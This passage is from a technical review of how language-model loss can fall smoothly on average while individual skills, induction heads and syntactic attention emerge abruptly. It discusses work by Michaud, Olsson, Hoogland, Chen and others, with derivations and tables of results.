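The predicted exponent fits less well. The average loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45, while the theory predicts 0.29. Michaud and colleagues attribute the gap to rare subtasks, which the network learned faster than expected. The time to learn a subtask varied as $f^{-0.81}$ rather than $f^{-1}$. But using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35. The finite number of subtasks probably accounts for some of the rest. The formula assumes infinitely many, increasingly rare subtasks, and with only 500 the average approaches its floor faster.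 After the first ten subtasks, the slope with respect to $n$ is already about 0.5 instead of 0.4.

Because the task was built from discrete skills, the experiment is not evidence about whether language consists of them too. To look for skills in language, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by gradient, the direction in which the parameters would move to improve each prediction. If tokens with similar gradients depend on the same skill, the group sizes should follow the power law. From how loss falls with model size in the Pythia family, they expected group size to fall with rank with an exponent of 1.08. They measured 1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The same method gave about 1.1 on the parity task, where the true exponent is 1.4. The result for language is compatible with the theory, but errors this large make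 it compatible with many other theories too.

They also concede that scaling in language models usually looks gradual, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many discrete skills. Their model does not include dependencies between skills.

### Where the plateau comes from

The quantization model assumes that a network learns each skill abruptly. An older paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), shows how this can happen in a network that only multiplies its input by two weight matrices in a row. A single matrix can compute anything this network can, but the two-matrix network learns quite differently.

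Their network learns which properties belong to which items, for instance that a canary can fly and an oak has bark. The statistics of the data split into independent patterns, such as animals versus plants or birds versus fish, and each pattern has a strength $s$ that reflects how much of the data it explains. If the weights start close to zero, the network learns each pattern along an S-curve, in a time proportional to $1/s$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Animals versus plants is the stronger pattern, so the network learns it before birds versus fish. With only one weight matrix, each pattern approaches its final value exponentially, without an initial plateau, and the network learns all of them at about the same time.

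Kangaslahti and colleagues credit this work with showing that many such transitions can sum to a smooth curve. The sum is smooth when there are many patterns with closely spaced strengths. If there were only a few patterns with very different strengths, the average would fall in visible stages.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, applied the same idea to the parity task. In their model, the strength $R_j$ of skill $j$ is the product of two adjustable numbers, and training has to raise it from nearly 0 to 1. The push on each number is proportional to the other one. While both are tiny, neither can move much, and as they grow they speed each other up. If the two numbers start out equal, then

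$$\frac{dR_j}{dt} = c\,f_j\,R_j\,(1-R_j)$$

where $c$ combines the learning rate and other constants. The solution is a sigmoid with sharpness $\lambda = c f_j$ and learning time

$$\tau_j = \frac{\ln(1/R_0 - 1)}{c\,f_j}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting strength. The learning time is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, which Michaud and colleagues had to assume. The total loss is the sum of the skills' squared errors, weighted by frequency, and Nam and colleagues prove that it falls as $t^{-\kappa/(\kappa+1)}$ when data and model size are not the limit.

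The solution also shows how sudden the drops are. The strength takes $4.39/\lambda$ steps to go from 10% to 90%, and as a fraction of the learning time $\tau_j$, this doesn't depend on the skill's frequency. The rise takes 64% of the learning time if the starting strength is 0.001, and 32% if it is a millionth. Smaller starting weights do make the transition sharper, as Saxe and colleagues point out, but only logarithmically. In this model, every skill has the same S-shape on a logarithmic axis, but rare skills appear slowly on an ordinary axis. With these starting strengths, a skill with a learning time of 100,000 steps would take between 32,000 and 64,000 steps to appear, which few people would call sudden in a run of 143,000 steps.

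Nam and colleagues compared the model with a real two-layer network. They fitted one constant, which slows the model's learning by a factor of 22, to a network learning a single skill, and then predicted when each of five skills would appear in another network. The predicted starting times were close, but the network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, because each skill required several neurons that learned at different speeds. In a small transformer, too, the time at which a skill reached 5% of full strength was inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. Michaud and colleagues had found a departure from that rule, but they measured when learning ended rather than when it began.

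The exact solution relies on a simplified model in which the skills are already built in and training only has to strengthen them. Each input involves exactly one skill, so the skills also cannot help or hinder one another.

### Gains that cancel losses

When skills do interact, the average can also hide a sudden drop that follows a rise in error. In Saxe and colleagues' example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the network first learns to separate animals from plants. Because one of the two animals flies, it becomes more likely to predict that a salmon can fly. It corrects this mistake only when it learns to separate birds from fish, but the overall error keeps falling throughout.

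Rises like this can keep the average steady even when many groups drop at once. If fifty of the thousand groups in the first example dropped by 2 nats together, the average would normally fall by 0.1 nats. But if the loss on the remaining 95% of tokens rose by about 0.105 nats over the same interval, the average would not change.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much cancellation goes on. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the loss on token $i$ between two checkpoints. They define the average size of a change, ignoring its sign, and the share of change that cancels out:

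$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \delta_i\right|}{\sum_i |\delta_i|}$$

If every token improves, $D$ is 0, and if gains and losses balance exactly, it is 1. The change in the average loss is then

$$|\delta L| = M\,(1-D)$$

They trained language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and compared the model at each step $t$ with the same model at step $2t$. Early in training, $D$ was about 0.5. Around step 5,000 it rose to about 0.95, while $M$ fell only from 0.75 to 0.5 nats. By the formula, the improvement in average loss per doubling of the step count fell from 0.375 nats to 0.025. Of this 15-fold drop, a factor of 10 came from increased cancellation and a factor of 1.5 from smaller changes on individual tokens.

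The last figure hides large changes in both directions. If the average size of a change is 0.5 nats but the net improvement is only 0.025, the loss must have fallen by about 0.26 nats per token on some tokens and risen by about 0.24 on others, with both figures averaged over the whole set. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning and think it explains why loss curves bend early in training. On log-log axes, the curves look like two straight lines, a steep one and then a much shallower one. The public curves of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, have the same bend.

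However, $D$ can be high even if tokens do not compete. If the losses on a million tokens jittered at random, the ups and downs would cancel almost perfectly and $D$ would be close to 1. Mircea and colleagues find that $D$ falls when they compare checkpoints further apart, which suggests that some of the changes reverse. Their better evidence for competition comes from the gradients. Around the time of the bend, the parameter changes that would lower the loss on different tokens came to oppose one another almost completely. After the bend, a linear estimate from a single update predicted the changes in token losses very well. They acknowledge that the estimate covers one update at a time, while cancellation seems to depend on interactions among many updates.

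In these measurements, the average loss changes by a small fraction of how much the loss on individual tokens does, so the average could hide a sudden drop on one group of tokens that coincides with a rise on another. None of the measurements shows that this happened. Finding such a case would require looking at the sign of each change as well as its size, and following the same tokens over several checkpoints to distinguish a lasting drop from a fluctuation.

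### Smooth scaling without separate skills

Other derivations of a power law don't assume a list of skills. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from two properties of text. First, more context makes the next token easier to predict, but with diminishing returns. The lowest loss that any predictor could reach with $n$ tokens of context approaches its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$. Second, the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, as $n^{-\beta}$.

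A model can learn to use a distant token only if the correlation stands out from chance. In a dataset of $P$ tokens, the random error in a measured correlation is about $P^{-1/2}$. Setting $n^{-\beta}$ equal to $P^{-1/2}$ gives the longest useful context, $n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the model quickly makes good use of everything within that range, the loss that remains above the limit is

$$(n^*)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

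For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. When they trained transformers from scratch on datasets of many sizes, the loss fell at the predicted rates, within the margins of error, over most of the range tested.

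This is a more demanding test than the quantization model has passed on language, because they fitted neither exponent to the curve they were predicting. They did need trained models to estimate $\gamma$, since counting every possible context is infeasible, but different kinds of model gave nearly the same value. The test covers a limited range, because even their largest datasets supported a useful context of only a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the theory holds for industrial models.

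The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues differs from the quantization model in that the pieces learned one at a time are ever longer stretches of context. Each length becomes useful above its own threshold of data. On TinyStories, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much data. When they plotted the loss at each context length separately and rescaled the axes by the predicted amounts, the curves fell on top of one another. The smooth total is therefore also a sum of similar curves at staggered positions, much like the convolution above on a logarithmic axis. But each of those curves is already an average over many tokens, and the derivation doesn't require any of them to be steep. The theory also describes separate models trained on different amounts of data, and doesn't predict the order of events within one run.

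In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) used data with no power law in it. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, generated random walks on it, and trained two-layer transformers to predict each next step. All points have roughly the same number of links, so the walks visit them about equally often, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially. The loss still followed a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75, which fitted far better than an exponential.

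A simple counting program illustrates how gradual learning could do this. It could solve the task by recording how often the walker goes from each point to each neighbour. Its estimates improve slightly with every observation, with no threshold, and Barkeshli and colleagues show that its average loss approaches the floor roughly as $1/D$, where $D$ is now the number of training tokens. The transformers' exponent was lower than the counting program's, so they were not simply counting.

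The experiment shows that a power law in the loss can arise without skills whose frequencies follow a power law. It doesn't show whether such frequencies cause the power law in language, where words and many other things do follow power laws. Comparing exponents may not settle this, because they are sensitive to the fitting method. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor $E$ can reduce a fitted exponent to less than half its proper value. Like Cagnetta and colleagues, they fitted average losses, which would look the same if the loss on each prediction had dropped in a single step.

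## Induction heads and the loss on repeated text

Evidence of sudden improvement has to come from the loss on single tokens or from inside the network, and induction heads provide both kinds. Researchers know how these attention heads work, so they can predict which tokens in a text should have a lower loss once the heads form, and then check whether they do.

### A circuit of two heads

After the text "Tom Baker locked the shop. An hour later Tom", the most likely next word is "Baker". If each word is one token, a transformer can predict this in two steps.

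In an early layer, a *previous-token head* copies information from each position to the next. It does this by putting nearly all its attention weight on the position just before. The numbers at "Baker" now include a mark for "Tom", and the numbers at "locked" include a mark for "Baker".

The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second "Tom", it puts most of its attention weight on positions whose mark matches the current token. The only such position is "Baker", the token after the earlier "Tom", so the head copies "Baker" forward and raises its logit. The earlier "Tom" itself gets little weight. Researchers call a set of components that work together like this a *circuit*.

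The circuit needs two layers because a head computes the weight between two positions only from what those positions contain. Before the first layer runs, the position of "Baker" contains no information about the "Tom" before it. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it is more than a stored table of common word pairs.

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well this description fits real heads. In two-layer models, he replaced a head's attention weights with idealised ones and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered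 about 65%, and letting the rule match two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The simple rule therefore leaves out a fair amount of what trained induction heads do.

The circuit can also take more than one form. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a version in which the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The induction head then attends to the next position.

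### Which tokens should improve

An induction head should lower the loss on an occurrence of a token if the preceding token appeared earlier in the text, the same token followed it there, and the model could not already predict it well. "Baker" after the second "Tom" meets all three conditions. The first "Baker" does not benefit, because there is no earlier copy. The loss should rise where the earlier text misleads the model, for instance if a later "Tom" is followed by "Hughes".

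Suppose an induction head raises the logit of "Baker" by 3. If the probability of "Baker" was 0.01, it rises to 0.17, and the loss on "Baker" falls by 2.8 nats. If the probability was already 0.9, the loss falls by only 0.1 nats. When the text continues with a different token, the boost lowers that token's probability, and the loss on it rises by 0.17 nats if "Baker" started at 0.01. From that starting probability, the boost lowers the average loss as long as copying is right more than about 6% of the time.

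The benefit should also grow with position, since later tokens have more earlier text to copy from.

### The change in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues looked for these effects in 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers. Some had only attention heads, and others also had MLPs, blocks of neurons that process each position separately. A series of full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers used the remaining models to test a change to the architecture or a second dataset, made up of books.

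They measured how much a model gains from context with an *in-context learning score*:

$$S = \bar\ell_{500} - \bar\ell_{50}$$

Here $\bar\ell_{500}$ is the average loss on the 500th token of each text and $\bar\ell_{50}$ the average on the 50th. A more negative score means that the model makes better use of the text in between. (Many papers use "in-context learning" for something narrower, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt.)

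Early in training, the gap in loss between positions 50 and 500 was less than 0.15 nats. It then widened to about 0.4 nats within a short window and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The two positions were fairly arbitrary, but others gave similar results.

A head counted as an induction head if it passed two tests on random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary word pairs is no help. The *prefix-matching* test repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much attention the head gave to the token that followed the current one in earlier repeats. The *copying* test measured whether the head raised the logit of the token it attended to.

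In every model with at least two layers, heads began to pass the prefix-matching test during the same window when the score changed. The average loss curve had a bump there, where it fell more steeply, but kept flattening everywhere else. One-layer models formed no induction heads, never gained much from context and had no bump in their loss curves.

The bump was visible because a large share of tokens improved at once. The average loss at position 500 fell by at least 0.25 nats more than at position 50. If the loss fell by 2 nats on every token that improved and rose on none, at least one in eight tokens at position 500 must have improved. In the earlier example, that would be 125 of the thousand groups dropping together.

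Olsson and colleagues report that the change happens between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their main account, and between 1 and 3 billion for the small models. The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, so the change took up around a fifth of their training. In the large models it happened 1–2% of the way through training.

The training schedule is an unlikely cause, because the one-layer models followed the same schedule and had no bump. The learning rate of the small models did rise until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the change, and weight decay changed at about 5 billion. All models trained on a given dataset received the same text in the same order, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence about timing.

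The score is stable later in training, but this means only that the losses at positions 50 and 500 fall by equal amounts. The loss on individual tokens can change a great deal meanwhile. A 13-billion-parameter model and a two-layer one also ended up with nearly the same score, because the larger model gained most of its advantage in the first ten tokens of a text, before either position.

### Losses on single tokens

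For the per-token analysis, Olsson and colleagues measured the loss on one token from each of their 10,000 texts, which gave them a list of 10,000 losses for each checkpoint.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a collection of lists varies most, and plotted each model's training as a path along the two main directions. If the same tokens kept improving in the same proportions, the path would be straight. In models with two or more layers, it turned sharply in the window of the bump, so the mixture of tokens that were improving had changed. The path of the one-layer model did not turn. (Two directions out of 10,000 show only large changes, and a sudden drop on a handful of tokens would leave no trace in such a plot.)

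To see which tokens were responsible, Olsson and colleagues compared the losses on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the change. Most of the differences involved repeated text. The loss on "leys", the last token of a later "The Dursleys", fell sharply. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The circuit should produce this pattern, including the higher loss on some tokens, but the evidence comes from one passage, and they call it anecdotal.

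A more systematic test uses the 10,000 tokens again. Let $\ell_{\text{start}}$ and $\ell_{\text{end}}$ be the lists of losses before and after the change. Dividing their difference by its length gives a direction $b$, and each head $h$ then gets a score $r_h$ for what happens when it is removed:

$$b = \frac{\ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}}}{\lVert \ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}} \rVert}, \qquad r_h = b \cdot (\ell_{\text{without } h} - \ell)$$

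A negative $r_h$ means that removing the head tends to undo the change in loss, raising losses that had fallen and lowering those that had risen. Induction heads had negative scores.

### Removing heads and smearing keys

Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations, each removing a head from a trained model. These are their strongest evidence because they intervene on the suspected cause. In the small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the change to the end of training. Removing most other heads improved the in-context learning score. The score is a difference between two losses, and it can improve when the model gets worse because damage to ordinary prediction leaves more for the context to contribute.

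The test runs the model once to save all its attention weights, then runs it again with those weights but without the output of the head being tested. A previous-token head contributes to the circuit by steering the attention of a later head, and the saved weights preserve that contribution even when the previous-token head's output is removed. The test can therefore show that the induction head matters, but it will understate the role of the previous-token head.

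In small models with MLPs, the ablations showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they account for most of it. MLPs can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effect of removing one head no longer measures that head's share. In the six-layer model, removing one induction head increased in-context learning instead of reducing it, and this exception is unexplained.

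Their other intervention changed the architecture. A head sets its attention weights by comparing the current position with a list of numbers at each other position, the *key*. In the "smeared key" models, each key is a blend of a position's own key and its predecessor's:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the proportion $s$, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The key at "Baker" can then carry information about "Tom" without an earlier head, so one layer is enough for induction. As predicted, with smeared keys, one-layer models went through the change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

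This links the timing of in-context learning to how easily a model can do induction, although smeared keys could also help with other uses of neighbouring words. Olsson and colleagues raise a similar worry about normal models, where the change might be the point at which layers first learn to work together, with induction heads as only one of several results.

### The weaker case for large models

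The full-scale models had no ablations, which would have required too much compute. Each model also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, at intervals that doubled each time. One checkpoint fell at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so the window from 2.5 to 5 billion contains at most one. The heads could have formed well over a billion tokens before or after the score improved, and the two changes would still have looked simultaneous.

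In large models, induction heads can do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed their tests on random tokens and also helped to translate between English, French and German, by attending to the word in the earlier language whose translation should come next. Another head matched lines such as "blue pear" and "gray strawberry" as a colour followed by a fruit, and gave about 65% of its attention to lines of the right kind. The loss on tokens that repeat an idea in different words might therefore also depend on induction heads. But these examples come from a finished model, so they do not show when that loss fell.

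*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a finding by Yin and Steinhardt, also from 2025, that a different set of attention heads, called function vector heads, is responsible for learning tasks from a few examples. This finding is compatible with the results on small models, because Olsson and colleagues measured how loss falls along a text, but it counts against induction heads as a general explanation of in-context learning.

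### Stages before and during the change

The change looks less like a single event when researchers measure more than the loss. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters through 50,000 steps. They divided its training into stages using the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how precisely the parameters must be set for the model to keep its current loss.

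To define it, take a point where the loss is at a local minimum, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is less than $\varepsilon$ above that minimum. In the simplest case, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. (It has nothing to do with the sharpness $\lambda$ of a sigmoid.) With a single parameter $w$ and an excess loss of $w^2$, $w$ can range between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the excess loss is $w^4$, the valley has a flatter bottom and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A higher coefficient thus means that more of the parameters matter, and Hoogland and colleagues also read it as a measure of the model's complexity.

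They estimated the coefficient at successive checkpoints and put a boundary between stages wherever its curve peaked, bottomed out or levelled off. They then looked for what the model had learned in each stage:

| Steps | Change in average loss (nats) | Change in coefficient | What developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
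| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

By the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were close to those of a table of word pairs. During the second stage, the heads that later formed the circuit began to use a shared part of the model's internal state, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed. Attention to the previous token then rose through the third and fourth stages, while the induction heads and the in-context learning score changed in the fourth. So the abrupt improvement came after thousands of steps of preparation, and the fourth stage itself lasted 8,500 steps, or 17% of the run.

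The totals in the table barely show where the circuit formed. For each tenfold increase in steps, the average loss fell by 1.4 nats in the second stage, 1.5 in the third and 1.3 in the fourth, before slowing to 0.7. A short bump could still lie inside one of the stages, but the averages alone show steady progress from step 900 to step 17,000.

In the latest version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues describe the link between the coefficient and the model's development as suggestive and leave open whether one causes the other. Training with other seeds gave similar stages, but they do not claim that other architectures or datasets would. They also cannot say exactly why the coefficient fell in the third stage, when the model apparently became simpler while its loss improved.

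Two follow-ups looked at individual attention heads in such models. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, computed a version of the coefficient for each head to trace how the heads specialise. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the circuit in the model Hoogland and colleagues studied consists of two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second.

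### Counting in context

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman and colleagues, 2024) shows the same progression from simple statistics to induction in a much simpler setting. According to Aoyama and colleagues, Edelman's team trained transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain used two to eight symbols. The probabilities kept changing during training, so the model had to estimate them from the current sequence rather than memorise them.

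The models went through three phases. They first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted each symbol according to how often it had occurred in the sequence so far, and finally according to how often it had come after the current symbol. For this last method, the models formed *statistical* induction heads, which attend to every symbol that followed an earlier copy of the current one instead of to a single match.

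If the sequence a b a b a a b a is followed by b, a model that gives both symbols equal probability has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, on that b. Five of the eight symbols are a, so a model that only counts symbols gives b a probability of 3/8, and its loss is 0.98. Of the four earlier a's, three came before a b, so a model that counts successors gives b a probability of 3/4, and its loss is 0.29. A model that goes through these three phases in order improves on average when it starts counting symbols, but its loss on this b rises before it falls. A sigmoid is monotonic, so it would describe this learning curve badly.

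### Abrupt circuits behind a smooth accuracy curve

In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues designed a problem that a model cannot solve by copying. The model gets four labeled items and then a fifth item to label. Each of three possible tasks assigns the labels differently. The fifth item is not among the first four, so the model has to work out from the examples which task applies and then recall the item's label under that task.

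A two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned this in three jumps, each with its own drop in loss and its own circuit. The first circuit did not use the examples, and its accuracy was 30–40% with three tasks to choose from. The second used the labels in the examples but not their pairing with items, and reached about 75%. The third combined each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does, and accuracy rose to 100%.

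Even without their items, labels can rule out answers. Minegishi and colleagues worked through a simplified version with two tasks, in which no two items share a label. The model has two candidate labels for the fifth item. If one of them already appears among the examples, it belongs to another item and must be wrong. With $K$ kinds of item, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. With nine kinds, the model can identify the right label this way half the time, and guessing in the other half brings accuracy to 75%.

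When the model had several heads per layer, different heads specialised in different circuits in parallel, and the jumps in accuracy became much less apparent. Minegishi and colleagues report that their measures of the circuits still changed abruptly, and suggest that the same may happen in large language models whose loss curves show no clear phases.

This result is closer to a hidden change than anything in the work on the bump, but the abrupt change is in attention, not in loss. Accuracy rises smoothly, and a softmax can make the change in attention look more abrupt than the underlying growth in attention scores. The loss on individual test questions would show whether the model improved suddenly on each one while its overall accuracy rose smoothly.

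### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether the timing of the change is predictable before training starts. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, varied the settings, and added public Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. They dated the change by the point at which the best prefix-matching score in the model began to rise. With $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence, the step at which this happened was close to

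$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Model size made no significant difference to the timing. Doubling the batch size makes the change happen in 23% fewer steps, but each step uses twice as much text, so the change takes 55% more tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and three seeds gave similar timings in each of six configurations. This makes it unlikely that the shared order of the data explains why the change happened at similar times in Olsson and colleagues' models.

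For Pythia's settings, the formula gives about step 390, between the saved checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. Many other public models have no checkpoints that early. The OLMo models' first checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens, when the change is probably already over.

The formula is less accurate for the models of Olsson and colleagues. They used sequences of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step. For those values the formula predicts a change at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but the window they report for small models starts at 1 billion. Their sequences were longer than those the formula is based on, and their text and learning-rate schedule were also different, so the constant probably differs between training set-ups.

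The amount of repetition in the text affected how fast the heads developed once they had started, but had no significant effect on when they started. To find out how much repetition is necessary, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of English and controlled two quantities. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, so that there is something to copy. *Reliability* is how often the same successor then follows. Across 60 models, reliability mattered more. At a reliability of 0.1, induction heads never formed, however high the frequency. The fitted boundary between success and failure was

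$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.01, the boundary lies at a reliability of about 0.89, so induction heads can start to form even when fewer than 1% of tokens complete a repeated pair. If the loss on each of those tokens dropped by 2 nats, the average would fall by less than 0.02 nats. Aoyama and colleagues did not measure this fall, but its estimated size suggests that the same circuit could form without a noticeable bump in the average loss. The change was visible in the average loss on ordinary text because ordinary text contains far more repetition.

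## Syntactic attention in masked language models

Nearly every sentence has grammatical structure, so a model that suddenly learns to use it should improve on enough tokens at once to show in the average loss. Chen and colleagues found a sudden drop of this kind in BERT's average loss. When they trained BERT models that could not easily learn the structure, the average loss fell gradually, while predictions on short pieces of text improved in abrupt steps. This second result, which takes up only a short appendix, is closer to a hidden drop than the first.

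### Reading a parse from attention

A *dependency parse* links each word in a sentence to the word it modifies or completes, which linguists call its parent. Here is the parse of "The bird builds ugly nests":

| Word | Parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | bird | determiner |
| bird | builds | subject |
| builds | none | main verb |
| ugly | nests | adjectival modifier |
| nests | builds | direct object |

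When a masked language model has to predict "nests", its best clues are the verb "builds" and the adjective "ugly". In a trained model, one attention head may link nouns to their adjectives and another may link verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation *syntactic attention structure* (SAS).

To measure it, they treat each head as a crude parser. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that a head gives to word $j$ when it updates word $i$. The head's guess for the parent of word $i$ is

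$$\hat{\jmath}(i) = \arg\max_{j \neq i}\; \max(A_{ij}, A_{ji})$$

which is the word with the strongest attention link to word $i$ in either direction. (BERT splits some words into several tokens. For these, they add up the attention going to the tokens and average the attention coming from them.)

No head is good at every relation, so the *unlabeled attachment score*, or UAS, uses the best head for each one. It is the percentage of words' parents that these heads find between them. The score is "unlabeled" because only the parent has to be right, not the name of the relation. Four words in the example have a parent, so finding three of those parents gives a score of 75%. The test text was 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*, which come with parses.

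An attention head can score fairly well without having learned any grammar. Three of the four links in the example join neighbouring words, so a head that attends only to neighbours will often be right. A sudden rise in the score is therefore more informative than its level.

### Minimal pairs

The other measure is a grammar test called BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is acceptable and the other is nearly identical but wrong, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

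BERT doesn't read from left to right, so it has no direct way to compute the probability of a sentence. The usual substitute is to hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities:

$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_i \ln P(x_i \mid \text{all the other tokens})$$

Each term is the negative of the loss on one token when all the other tokens are visible, so BERT passes a pair when the acceptable sentence has the lower total loss.

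An average over all 67 BLiMP sets hides differences between syntactic phenomena. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, collected English BLiMP scores from 25 papers. The median model scored over 85% on every kind of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, but below 75% on several other phenomena, including quantifiers. According to the review, BLiMP also covers only a limited part of English syntax.

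### One drop in the loss, two events

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-Base on Wikipedia and a collection of books, using three random seeds. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens, and the model had to predict about 20,000 of them. They planned a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000 because some runs became numerically unstable after that.

In all three runs, the average loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. The attachment score spiked at the start of this fall and then levelled off, while the loss kept dropping. BLiMP accuracy rose abruptly later in the same fall. The break in the attachment score is called the *structure onset* and the break in BLiMP accuracy the *capabilities onset*. Both are dated with the break-point formula, and, as described earlier, both still appear when continuous measures are used.

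The average loss curve therefore has one steep drop where two changes happened in succession, and a reader could not distinguish them from the curve alone. Neither change was strictly hidden, since the average loss was falling fast during both.

The *intrinsic dimension* of the model's representations, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe them, fell for most of training but rose between the structure onset and the capabilities onset. The team also fine-tuned checkpoints on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and results on most of the tasks improved abruptly at the structure onset.

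On most BLiMP tasks, accuracy clearly improved at the capabilities onset, but on some it had first fallen at the structure onset. In causal models too, accuracy can follow very different curves on different grammar tasks. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) plots accuracy on all 67 BLiMP tasks for a model with 124 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. Accuracy on a few tasks stayed well below chance, and on one of them it rose early in training and then gradually declined.

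The timing also varies between BERT training runs. In the MultiBERTs runs, the change in attention was over by step 20,000, although the training recipe was largely the same.

### Promoting and suppressing syntactic attention

Two changes in succession could have a common cause, so Chen and colleagues intervened. They added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \rho \sum_{(i,j)} \Big(\max_h A^h_{ij} + \max_h A^h_{ji}\Big)$$

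$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on the hidden words. The sum covers every pair of words that the parse links, and each maximum covers all the heads in the model. (The paper writes $\lambda$ for $\rho$.) A positive $\rho$ penalizes the strongest attention between related words, which suppresses SAS, while a negative $\rho$ rewards that attention and promotes SAS. The parses came from an automatic parser because no hand-annotated parses exist for the whole of Wikipedia.

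The table gives the ordinary loss and the BLiMP accuracy, averaged over three seeds:

| Model | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| SAS promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| SAS suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| SAS suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

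(The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens. The batch size and sequence length imply about 13 billion.)

Promoting SAS helped early in training but hurt later. By step 100,000 the promoted model's loss was 0.62 nats higher than the baseline's, so the baseline typically gave the right token 1.9 times as much probability. The two models still had the same BLiMP scores, so the promoted model had learned the grammar that BLiMP tests as well as the baseline had.

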